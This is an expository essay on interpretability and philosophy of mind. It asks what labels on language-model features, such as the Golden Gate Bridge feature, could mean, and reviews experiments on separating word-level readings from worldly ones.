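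The decoding requirement is the more valuable part of Heemskerk's argument, because it excludes many candidate contents without appealing to anyone's purposes, and so leaves the theorist fewer to choose from. It could exclude properties that merely tend to occur with faces, such as the presence of hands. Egan already requires that the system use a state in a way that supports the capacity, and decoding gives experimenters a way to test that requirement.

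The 50 numbers describe both the face on the screen and, with allowance for size and position, the image of that face on the monkey's retina, so they do not by themselves determine whether the content is proximal or distal. A later stage that can decode one can decode the other. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to change one while keeping the other fixed, for instance by turning the screen at an angle, which narrows the face on the retina but not on the screen. If the cells continued to follow the shape on the screen, that would be evidence for the distal reading.

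## How a language-model feature gets its label, and what the label could mean

An experimenter recording from a monkey's face cells can show the monkey a face. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside AI models, often can give a language model only text. Yet they name many of its internal states after people, cities and bridges. What such a name could mean depends on what the state is and how researchers choose the name.

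### From tokens to vectors

A language model is a large network of simple numerical units that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of "statistical relationship", which a model might receive as "stat", "istical" and "relationship".

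The model stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in its vocabulary. A series of layers then adjusts the vector at each position in the text, partly by drawing on the vectors at other positions. The vector for "bridge" therefore changes differently after "Golden Gate" than after "a hand of". The model uses the last layer's vectors to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

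In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers compare these probabilities with the actual next token in a huge collection of text. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer changes the vectors, to make that token more probable in similar contexts. As a result, tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Many developers then train the model further on people's judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reviewers compare answers, a separate network learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers that this network scores highly.

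Tokens are to a text-only model roughly what the pattern on the retina is to a person. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, call tokens the "eye" of current language models. They point out that a model cannot see the shape of the letter c, though it can learn from text that a c resembles a circle with a piece missing on the right.

### Splitting a vector into features

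A vector inside a model has many entries, and a single entry rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. Many researchers suspect that models instead use directions, which are particular combinations of entries, and fit in more directions than a vector has entries by letting them overlap slightly. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) relied on both ideas in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, their study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They used vectors from the model's middle layer to train a sparse autoencoder, a much simpler network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list.

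The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder computes how active each feature is. For a vector x, the activation of feature i is

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ),

where eᵢ is a list of weights, aᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from the activations. Each feature has a direction dᵢ, and the reconstruction is

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … ,

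where b is a constant vector. Training adjusts all these weights and constants to minimize the average, over many vectors, of

|x − x̂|² + λ · (f₁(x)|d₁| + f₂(x)|d₂| + …).

The term |x − x̂|² measures how badly the reconstruction fits. The rest is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its size.

Suppose that x is (3, 4). A feature whose direction and encoder weights are both (0.6, 0.8), with a constant of −1, has an activation of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 4. It rebuilds x as (2.4, 3.2), so the squared error is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A pair of features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and activations of 3 and 4 would rebuild x exactly. If λ is 5, the value Templeton and colleagues used, the total is 1 + 5 × 4 = 21 for the single feature and 5 × 7 = 35 for the pair, so training favours the single feature. If λ were 0.1, the totals would be 1.4 and 0.7, and training would favour the pair. The features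 therefore depend partly on a setting that researchers choose.

Researchers also choose how many features there will be. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65 percent of the variation in the model's vectors. In the largest autoencoder, about 65 percent of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

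### How feature 31,164,353 got its name

Training gives each feature a number and a direction but no name. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues passed a large body of text through the model and the autoencoder, ranked passages by how strongly they activated a feature, and looked for what the top passages had in common. For feature 31,164,353 of the largest autoencoder, the published examples all contain the words "Golden Gate Bridge". One mentions a park next to the bridge, another describes travellers hurrying to reach it before sunset, and a third compares the colour of something else to the bridge's. They labelled the feature "Golden Gate Bridge".

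A language model can do this reading in place of a person, which makes it practical to label large numbers of features. Templeton and colleagues reused an automated procedure from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), their group's earlier study of a very small model. To check the bridge label, they gave Claude 3 Opus, another of Anthropic's models, a scoring guide and roughly 1,000 examples of text that activated the feature, and asked how well each matched the label. Claude 3 Opus judged all the examples with strong activations highly consistent with it. The feature also activated more weakly on other tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. Templeton and colleagues say they chose this feature and three others for being easy to interpret, so the result does not show how well labels fit in general.

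*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes on the online forum LessWrong, objects to naming features after their strongest examples, on the grounds that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens, and the 50 strongest activations all concern the bridge, but only 150 of the other 950 do. The label is then right for all 50 of the strongest activations but for only 20 percent of all 1,000. A participant in the discussion of the notes suggested treating such a feature as active only above about half of its maximum. That would make the label more accurate, but only by leaving out most of what the feature does.

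The labeller compares the feature's activity with passages, never with the bridge itself, and connects the passages to the bridge by knowing what the words mean.

### Two chains of causes

A bridge in California can affect the feature through two chains of causes. The training chain starts with the bridge, which people see, photograph or hear about. Some of them write about it, developers collect the text, and training on it shapes the model's weights. The prompt chain starts when someone gives the model a text. Software splits the text into tokens, the layers transform the vectors, and the feature becomes active to some degree. The chains meet inside the model, because the vector in the middle layer depends on both the weights and the prompt.

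Whenever someone sees a cat, the cat is among the causes of brain state S on that occasion, but the bridge can be absent from the prompt chain. A person who types a question about the bridge may never have been to San Francisco, and she may be asking about a film. One could try to extend the prompt chain back through her words to the bridge, but Williams notes that people often use words far from the things they refer to, since they talk about what is absent, past, false or invented.

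The label also only names a thing, so it does not state a condition under which the feature's activity would be accurate. If the condition were that the bridge is nearby, almost every activation would be an error. More plausibly, the feature might represent certain strings of tokens, text on a certain topic, or the bridge itself as the thing under discussion. These three readings have different implications for the imaginary cases below.

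| What the feature represents | Link in the chains | A Japanese passage about the bridge activates it | An English passage about a café called Golden Gate Bridge activates it | The city paints the bridge grey, but the model still combines the feature with one for *orange* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tokens of the English name | The prompt, as the model receives it | Error | Accurate | Not affected |
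| Text on the topic of the bridge | The prompt, as its writer meant it | Accurate | Error | Accurate, if most texts still call the bridge orange |
| The bridge | The start of the training chain | Accurate | Error | Error |

The known facts count against the view that the feature represents particular tokens. In its public announcement, Anthropic called the feature "sensitive to mentions of" the bridge and reported that it responds to discussions in Japanese, Chinese and Greek as well as English, languages whose texts consist largely of different tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet also accepts images, and the feature responds to pictures of the bridge even though Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on text. Bennett's condition for attributing thoughts to animals applies here too. The occasions when the feature is strongly active share the bridge as their subject, but they don't share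 any single string of tokens.

The same facts do not favour reading the label as the bridge over reading it as the topic, because the passages in four languages and the photograph all have the bridge as their topic. The two readings would differ only if the bridge changed and the passages and photograph did not.

### The label as a gloss

Egan's division between theory and gloss fits this case easily. The theory proper would include the function the encoder computes, so in the small example, the mathematical content of an activation of 4 is that function's value for the vector (3, 4). It would also include the statistics of which texts activate the feature, and what the model's later layers do with the activation. The environmental facts would connect texts with the world. For example, people who write "Golden Gate Bridge" usually mean one bridge in San Francisco, and much of what they write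 about it is true. Together, these facts could explain why the model gives a tourist useful directions, without assuming that any of its states represents the bridge.

The label would then be a gloss that connects the arithmetic with something people recognize. On Egan's view, a researcher asking why the model's next token is "Francisco" might say that the feature represents a topic, while one asking how the tourist found the bridge might say that it represents the bridge. Egan also requires the system to use the state, which a list of top passages does not show. Templeton and colleagues likewise say that a label needs evidence both that the concept is present when the feature is active and that changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way. A label that rests on top passages alone is what Egan calls a placeholder.

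It is less certain that the feature is a vehicle in Egan's sense. One feature in the autoencoder with 1 million features responds to popular tourist attractions, including the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. The same passage can activate a feature for one bridge or a feature for tourist attractions in general, depending on which autoencoder the researchers apply, even though the model's vector is the same. Mace and Roskies could take this to support their claim that purposes affect the choice of vehicles as well as contents. Egan could answer that only the directions the model's later layers respond to are vehicles, whichever directions an autoencoder finds. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the autoencoder's features hypotheses about which directions are vehicles.

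Cummins would say that the label is incomplete until someone names a target. He would also consider the features for landmarks and cities together, as parts of one simulation. The feature corresponds to a name if the target is how names go together in text, and to a bridge if the target is the geography of California. Both may be correct, although the system may simulate one target better than the other. On his 1996 account, functions fix targets, so the target would depend on whether a language model has any function besides predicting text.

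Dennett would probably compare the feature with the coin detector in Panama. Suppose a distant city built an exact copy of the bridge, gave it the same name and used the same model, with the same weights, to answer visitors' questions. On his account, the feature could come to represent the copy because of this new use, though at first there might be no right answer about which bridge it represented. He could also say that the model thinks the bridge is in San Francisco if attributing that belief is the best way to predict its answers, even if no autoencoder ever found a feature for the bridge.

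### Whether training connects the feature with the bridge

Other philosophers argue that a language model's states can be about the world regardless of anyone's purpose in describing them. They have to answer a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph, and a superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one speaker. The octopus can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but Bender and Koller think its signals mean nothing to it, because it has no way to connect them with coconuts.

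Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that some models do have the connection that the octopus seems to lack. (Coelho Mollo had defended the coherence of content pragmatism in 2017.) They first distinguish five things called "grounding": a representation's link to sensory representations, to other words, to a common understanding between speakers, to a store of knowledge, or to the thing it refers to. The last, referential grounding, is the one that matters, because the others link representations only to other representations.

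In a summary of the version they published in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about something in the world, however indirectly, and training, learning or evolution must have selected the state because it carries that information. They argue that text can supply the information because its writers live in the world and what they write reflects it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it from others. The chain from the bridge through training to the weights would be another case of learning from testimony. On their view, a model's states can therefore refer to uranium "irrespective of any interpreter's gloss".

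The condition about selection is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that predicting the next token is a task within language. But reviewers in RLHF typically rank answers partly by whether they are true, and the truth of an answer about a bridge depends on the bridge. They think that if a state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers, its function is to carry information about the world, and it misrepresents when it leads to a false answer. More tentatively, they suggest that prediction alone may be enough in tightly structured domains. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the board position, because those states improve its predictions.

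Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from RLHF faces a version of the problem of proximal and distal causes. Training rewards answers that the scoring network rates highly, the network was fitted to the reviewers' preferences, and the reviewers go by what they believe. Suppose most reviewers think the bridge is named after its colour, when it is actually named after the strait it crosses. Training would then reward the false answer. Millikan could rule out shadows on the retina as the content of the frog's state because flies, not shadows, kept frogs alive. In RLHF, approval plays the role that survival plays for the frog, and a false answer that reviewers approve of does just as well as a true one. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that reviewers are usually right about such matters, so approval depends on the facts. They can also reply that reviewers assess claims about bridges, not strings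 of tokens. This second reply seems right, and it is a good reason to think that RLHF gives a model functions that go beyond text. But it does not show that those functions extend to the bridge itself and not just to what people believe about it.

Commenters on the summary raised a more general doubt, with Wojciech Kryszak observing that engineers also tune the internal states of ordinary industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour, and that people judge the success in both cases. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that a controller's states represent something simple, such as a temperature, because they do not claim that a system with such states has a mind or understands anything. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with them that referential grounding is the kind that matters but argues that they leave the problem unsolved.

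Even if their account is correct, the label on a particular feature may be wrong. Nobody has shown that feature 31,164,353 survived RLHF because it carried information about the bridge. Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that the contents of a model's states may be partly "alien", because training need not divide the world as people do. The feature's weaker responses to similar bridges and other monuments would fit this. Its content might be something in the world that English has no word for, and "Golden Gate Bridge" would then be a rough translation.

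### Correspondences that a model uses

Williams approaches the question through structure, as Cummins does. Researchers have found that patterns in models' vectors match patterns in the world. In 2021, for example, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared three models' vectors for colour words with a standard map of how similar people find different colours. The match was modest but statistically significant, and words for similar colours tended to have similar vectors. Like Cummins's critics, Williams argues that such a match is not enough for representation. The match might also arise because people use words like "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that reflect how the colours look, and the model relies only on how people use the words.

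On his account, a correspondence can ground content only if the system exploits it. This requires that the system's processing be causally sensitive to the internal relations that make up the correspondence, and that the system's success depend on how close the correspondence is. To illustrate causal sensitivity, he cites work by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick on how models answer questions about capital cities. They found that certain layers add a vector that turns a country into its capital. When they took the vector from a prompt about Poland and added it where the model was about to answer "China", the model tended towards "Beijing". In 37 percent of cases, though, adding the vector had no effect.

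Suppose that in a toy model the points for France, Poland and Australia are (2, 1), (5, 1) and (7, 1), and that adding (0, 3) gives (2, 4), (5, 4) and (7, 4), from which the model produces "Paris", "Warsaw" and "Canberra". The addition may correspond to the relation between a country and its capital, or to a relation between words that tend to occur together. These relations can differ. Williams thinks it likely, for example, that "Australia" occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". He proposes changing a model's vectors to fit each relation more closely and seeing which change improves its performance more.

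The experiment requires a standard of performance, and Williams, following Shea, takes it from the model's training history. He imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to produce the most probable next token, since people still write "Warsaw". In pre-training only the actual next token matters, so a purely pre-trained model has the task of prediction. RLHF penalizes answers because of what they mean, so it can give a model the task of answering truthfully. Williams agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière on this point, and his argument faces the same difficulty about reviewers' beliefs, since reviewers who had not heard about the move would also prefer "Warsaw".

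Williams allows that a model without RLHF may represent more than text. To predict what someone with a poor grasp of geography would write, a model might first use the actual capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth. Whether models do this is an empirical question that he thinks existing studies do not settle. In one study, for instance, pushing models' vectors away from a city's true latitude and longitude made the models worse at naming the city's country. Williams notes that the researchers did not compare this effect with that of disturbing a correspondence to word statistics, and that they scored pre-trained models by the truth of their answers when probability was the right standard.

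A single feature's activation has no structure for the world to match, so Williams's account would apply to the relations between the bridge feature and others, such as those for San Francisco or other bridges. The top passages do not show whether the model uses these relations.

### Content or statistics

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how any system first comes to have representations, and uses language models as an illustration. Wu distinguishes states that merely carry information, as smoke does about fire, from states that compress statistical patterns in data and from what the paper calls content-manipulable representations. Such a representation is directed at something, the system's operations on it are sensitive to what it is about, and it can be wrong in a way that the system's own organization registers as a failure. Nobody disputes that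 a language model's vectors compress statistics, but Wu asks whether they are also content-manipulable representations.

The proposed diagnostic uses cases in which content and word statistics favor different answers. A system that has content-manipulable representations should follow the content in such cases. Wu cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models did well when familiar patterns led to the right answer and often failed otherwise, for example when a problem kept its logical structure but lost its usual connection with common sense. Wu considers these findings consistent with states tuned to statistics, but says they do not prove that language models lack content. The findings are also weak evidence about the models of 2026, which solve many problems that earlier ones could not, and errors in logic are weak evidence about whether a feature represents a bridge.

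It is unclear what it would mean for content, rather than statistics, to drive a model's processing. Each layer responds only to numbers, just as nerve cells respond only to chemical and electrical signals, so content cannot be an extra cause alongside the vehicle. The question makes sense only if it is about which pattern the outputs follow when several are available. This is close to Williams's requirement that success depend on a particular correspondence. Wu's requirement that the system itself register its errors is much stricter. On the dark night, S is wrong if its content is *cat*, even if the viewer never discovers that she saw a rat.

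Wu also raises a worry for Coelho Mollo and Millière. Theories that derive content from selection apply only to states that a system already uses to guide what it does, and Wu argues that an account of the origin of representation must also explain that use. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that training can select a state for its effects on later layers before the state represents anything. In a note on Egan, Wu adds that even if content is a matter of interpretation, something must make a system eligible for the interpretation. Egan has an answer, since her conditions about tracking and use do not mention content. For the bridge feature, the 2024 labelling procedure gives good evidence that strong activations vary with mentions of the bridge. Whether later layers use the feature to track the bridge, or only the words that usually accompany its name, depends on what the model does when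 one appears without the other.

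## Experiments that separate token readings from worldly readings

In an invented example, researchers are choosing between two labels for a feature in a language model, "words for deception" and "someone deceives". They run 1,000 passages through the model and sort them by whether they contain words such as "lied" or "tricked" and whether anyone in them deceives someone.

| The passage contains | Example | Passages | Feature fires on |
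|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving and words for it | A buyer learns that the seller lied to her | 60 | 57 |
| Words for it only | A dictionary entry for "deceive" | 40 | 38 |
| Deceiving only | A seller tapes over a warning light before showing a car | 30 | 3 |
| Neither | A recipe | 870 | 0 |

A label's recall is how often the feature fires on passages the label fits. Its precision is how often the label fits passages on which the feature fires. The feature fires on 98 passages. "Words for deception" fits 100 passages, including 95 of those 98, so its recall is 95 percent and its precision is 97 percent. "Someone deceives" fits 90 passages, including 60 of the 98, so its recall is 67 percent and its precision is 61 percent.

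If the sample had contained only the 930 passages with both or neither, the feature would have fired on 57 of the 60 passages that the labels fit and on no others. Both labels would then have had 95 percent recall and 100 percent precision. Only the other 70 passages can separate the labels, and an ordinary sample may contain few of them, because people who write about deception usually use words for it.

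A better score does not by itself show what the feature represents. Someone who prefers the worldly label can say that the feature represents deceiving, that it relies on words as evidence, and that the 38 passages with the words but no deceiving are errors, like the rat on the dark night. The words are good evidence, since someone deceives in 60 of the 100 passages that contain them but in only 30 of the 900 that do not. Scoring labels by how well they match activations also tends to favour whatever is closest to the feature in the causal chain, just as ranking causes by reliability favours the retinal pattern over the cat.

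There is a theoretical reason to expect states that work this way. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts, such as a topic, generate both the text so far and the next token. They prove that, under some further conditions, a model that predicts the next token perfectly has vectors of approximately the form

f(x) = A · log p(c | x) + b,

where x is the text so far, log p(c | x) lists the logarithms of the probabilities of the possible concepts given that text, and A and b are constants. In the invented example, the logarithm of the probability that someone deceives is about −0.5 when the words are present and −3.4 when they are absent. A state of this kind would therefore rise with the words even in passages where nobody deceives anyone. The theorem does not settle whether the concept is an event in the world or only what the writer had in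 mind, since either could generate the text.

The stronger evidence against the worldly label is that the feature fires on only 3 of the 30 passages with deceiving only. The taped warning light is also evidence of deception. If the model can identify the seller as dishonest, it has used that evidence somewhere, but this feature does not represent it. If the model cannot, the feature may be inactive because the model has not detected the dishonesty.

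### Keeping the subject and changing the words

Researchers can write passages that separate a subject from its usual words. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a description of a thing and asked for its name. "Earth's natural satellite" and a description of something round that glows in the night sky share almost no words, but both should lead to "moon". LLaMA3-70B gave exactly the right word for 79.5 percent of descriptions after seeing one example, and for 89.5 percent after seeing 24. The results were consistent across different descriptions of the same thing, and got worse when Xu and colleagues scrambled the word order.

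They also compared the model's vectors with static word vectors. A static vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, based on which words tend to occur near it, so it does not change with the sentence. When people picked the odd one out of three pictures of objects, the model's vectors predicted their choice 52 percent of the time and the static vectors 43 percent (guessing would give 33 percent). These results support the view that the vectors represent the subject rather than any particular string of tokens, at least for ordinary objects and for the model's vectors as a whole. But the model's vectors were compared with people's words and judgements, so the results do not show whether the model's vectors represent the moon or what people think and write about it.

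Individual features have done worse on similar tests. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that respond more strongly to reasoning, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, than to ordinary web text. Earlier researchers had labelled such features "reasoning". For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and text, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features with the largest difference in response. They found the tokens that activated each feature most, inserted a few into web text without reasoning, and measured how much the feature's activation rose.

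Between 45 and 90 percent of the features responded, counting those whose activation rose by as little as a fifth of a standard deviation. By comparison, the difference between reasoning and web text averaged about 0.7 to 1 standard deviation. In the 14 combinations that cover the main models, between 23 and 66 of the 100 features showed a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations. For these features, a few tokens are enough to produce much of the response that had suggested the label.

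Ma and colleagues then had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples for 248 features that had not responded to the inserted tokens. For each feature, it wrote passages that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and it reworded the reasoning that had activated the feature most, without changing its meaning. It found counterexamples of both kinds for every feature, so none met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Many of the features responded to phrases that introduce a plan or an academic explanation.

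This favours interpreting the features Ma and colleagues chose in terms of wording, on stretches of 64 tokens. But a search for counterexamples does not measure how often a label is wrong, since a determined search could probably find a few even for a label that was right 99 times out of 100. Ma and colleagues also point out that a model may spread information about reasoning over many features, which their test would miss.

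They give a reason why sparse autoencoders might pick up verbal cues. Training an autoencoder penalizes activations, with a strength set by λ. In their simplified model, where the features' directions are at right angles to one another, the best compromise between accuracy and the penalty is to reduce each activation by λ/2 and drop any activation smaller than that. Suppose that the word "wait" contributes 4 to the model's vector along one direction, and everything else about the reasoning contributes 1 along each of 16 other directions. The two parts have the same squared length, since 4² = 16 and 16 × 1² = 16. If λ is 2, "wait" keeps an activation of 3 and the other 16 fall to zero, so the autoencoder has an active feature for the cue but none for the reasoning.

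Banning the word for an emotion is only a partial control, because a story about grief that never uses the word still contains many words that go with grief. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reexamined a study in which Sofroniew and colleagues found directions in the vectors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the emotions of characters in stories. The model had written the stories under instructions never to use the word for the emotion or its synonyms. Sofroniew and colleagues did not release the stories, so Barenholtz used stories about 12 emotions that another researcher had generated from the same instructions. Barenholtz replaced each story with the average of the static vectors of its words, which discards word order and any processing a language model might do. These averages were enough to identify the right emotion for 41 to 51 percent of new stories, compared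 with 8 percent for random guessing.

Sentences about pain gave a similar result. A direction that Barenholtz built from averaged static vectors ranked a pain sentence above a matched control sentence 85 to 88 percent of the time. The figure for 25 language models was 91 to 100 percent. The models also separated pain from intense positive experiences, which the static vectors did only weakly. So the models' vectors contain more than a tally of words, but a tally alone would produce much of the evidence for a "pain" label.

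Experiments that keep the words the same but change which person is the subject avoid this difficulty. "Ann lied to Bob" and "Bob lied to Ann" contain the same words, so a feature that fires only when Ann is the liar must depend on more than which words occur. Sofroniew and colleagues also used scenarios in which one quantity changes but the wording hardly does, and Barenholtz expects tests like these to provide the best evidence about the model itself. But even a feature that passed these tests might represent what the sentence says about Ann rather than Ann herself.

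### Labels that change with the sample of text

A label may fit every example a researcher has seen and still depend on where the examples came from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this with BERT, an early language model from Google, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They collected about 625,000 sentences from four sources and looked at the ten sentences from each source that most strongly activated a given neuron, a single entry in the model's vector. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website asked about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. They counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four sources.

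Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether it contained a neuron's top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the neurons' sets, 14 percent of the random sets, and 82 percent of the sets for arbitrary directions in the model's vector space. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. They also explain that each source occupies its own region of the space. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron stands for anything in particular. The result favours neither a token reading nor a worldly one, since none of the three labels for neuron 221 holds when the source changes.

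The invented feature could mislead researchers in the same way. If their sample had come from court reports and had included no passages that use words for deception without anyone deceiving, the feature would have fired on 60 passages, and someone would have deceived someone in all 60. "Someone deceives" would then have had a precision of 100 percent, and "words for deception" only 95 percent.

Some ways of scoring labels make such mistakes hard to notice. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL and to score the labels. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the labels of 300 of the roughly 1,700 highest-scoring neurons. These labels had a recall of 64 percent and a precision of 50 percent, as the invented example defines those terms (the paper swaps them).

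A bad label can score well. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" but be labeled "year 2000 and 2001". The scoring procedure uses five passages that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages contains it is about half a percent, so the procedure will almost never catch the mistake.

Although Huang and colleagues treat a label as a set of strings, which seems to commit them to a token reading, their set for "years between 2000 and 2003" includes both "2001" and "the year before 2002", which belong together because they refer to the same year. A test would need strings of both kinds to separate the year from its usual name, but Huang and colleagues suggest that "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003" alone could stand in for the whole set. The low scores count against many of the labels on either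 reading, though the scores are for individual neurons in a small, old model, not for the features of an autoencoder.

A sample of text can also fail to activate a feature at all. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, studied 1,850 autoencoder features for the model Gemma-2 2B that a public database listed as never active. They wrote new prompts based on the tokens that each feature makes more or less likely in the model's output. The prompts activated 62 percent of the features from the main vectors that pass between layers and 9 percent of those from inside the layers. About three-quarters of the activated features responded to a prompt containing only a start marker and one other token. A single token hardly has a subject, so the worldly reading can explain little about these responses, but they do not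 show how the features respond to ordinary passages.

### What activates a feature and what the feature does

Gur-Arieh and colleagues mainly studied how features affect the model's output. They describe a feature that is active on text about competition in business and makes words about war more likely in the output. Together, these two findings suggest that the feature helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". This evidence favours a reading in terms of words. A bidding war involves no armed conflict, so a researcher who labelled the feature "armed conflict" from its output alone would be wrong about the subject.

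One study compared three ways of writing labels, using thousands of features and neurons from four models. The usual method starts from the passages that activate a feature most. The second uses the tokens that the feature's direction favours or disfavours most, and the third uses the tokens whose scores change when the feature's activation is increased. To test a label as a description of what activates the feature, the researchers had a model write five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that should not, then checked which set had the higher average activation. To test the label as a description of what the feature does, they increased the activation of the feature, and then of two others, while the model was writing. A language model then judged which of the three sets of texts matched the label.

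The usual labels typically did better on the activation test and worse on the output test, often by a wide margin. Labels that combined information about inputs and outputs did best overall. Gur-Arieh and colleagues then compared two labels for each of 100 features by hand, one based on activating passages and one on output tokens. The labels were similar in 41 cases, and in 23 the output label was more general. In another 23 they described different aspects that made sense together, and in 13 they seemed unrelated. All these labels had passed both tests, so labels for features in general may disagree more.

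Neander and Millikan disagree about the toad in a similar way. Neander assigns content by what the toad's cells respond to, and Millikan by how using the state helped the toad's ancestors survive. Neander also allows that the same activity may both describe something and instruct the toad to turn, and the war feature seems to work like that. But turning gets the toad a meal, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured text as both the feature's input and its output. Labels based on output tokens can improve an account of what a feature does without showing that it represents anything beyond text.

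Changing a neuron's activation can at least show whether the model uses that neuron. Huang and colleagues tested this by moving activations from one run of the model to another. To test a label about years, for example, one can record the neurons' activations while the model processes "The year after 2000 is" and insert them while it processes "The year after 2023 is". If the neurons carry the year, the model should now continue with "2001". The tasks involved numbers, verbs, times and places. On most of them, though not those about numbers, the neurons that the GPT-4 labels picked out had about the same effect as random ones. Neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant tokens had much more effect, so the problem was largely with the labels, not the method.

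Even a successful experiment of this kind may not separate the two readings. Suppose researchers increase the activation of the deception feature while the model is writing a story, and more characters "lie" and "trick" people. Both labels predict this. The researchers would learn more by increasing the activation while the model is reading about the seller, then asking it whether the buyer should trust him. A change in the answer would suggest that the feature affects what the model infers about people as well as its vocabulary. Ma and colleagues ran a similar small-scale test on three supposed reasoning features. Increasing the activation left the model's score on difficult mathematics problems unchanged for one feature and lowered it for the other two, but they do not regard such scores as a reliable guide to whether a feature encodes reasoning.

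### Board positions and lists of moves

A board game makes it easier to separate the text from what the text is about. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move turns over any unbroken line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the same colour. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move from the moves so far. Gurnee and Tegmark write in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) that the network developed an explicit representation of the state of the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later showed that this representation was linear, meaning that weighted sums of the entries in the network's vectors can recover the board.

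Although the list of moves determines the board, a state that represents the board can be distinguished from one that represents the list, because different lists can lead to the same position. Starting from the usual opening position, the moves f5, d6, c3, d3, c4 and the moves f5, d6, c4, d3, c3 do so. A state that represents the board should be the same after both, while a state that represents the list should differ. The same moves in a different order can also lead to different positions. If White now plays b3, Black c6 and White f4, the board has nine white discs and three black ones. If White plays f4 first and b3 last, with Black's c6 again in between, there are six of each. A network that only kept track of which squares each player had used could not distinguish these positions.

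A weighted sum of the network's activations cannot apply the rule for turning discs over, so if it recovers the board, the network has probably already computed the position. This favours the view that the network represents the board rather than the list of moves, though only for one game with fixed rules. But the board also summarizes everything in the past moves that affects which moves are legal later, so no game can distinguish "the position is such-and-such" from "the moves so far allow such-and-such continuations". A network could also learn all this from computer-generated games, with no physical board. Dennett would probably say that nothing settles which of these two contents the network represents.

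### Maps and dates from word statistics

Texts about the world do not determine the facts the way a list of moves determines a board position. Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether models nevertheless recover facts about places and dates. They ran 39,585 place names through Meta's Llama-2 models and took the vector at the last token of each name. They then trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, to predict each place's latitude and longitude, and tested it on names not used in training. They did the same for the death years of 37,539 historical figures.

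They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means worse. For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City, many of which are obscure. Soon afterwards, *More than Correlation* (2023) reported that probes could also locate cities from the vectors of two other models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and presented this as evidence of a spatial model of the world.

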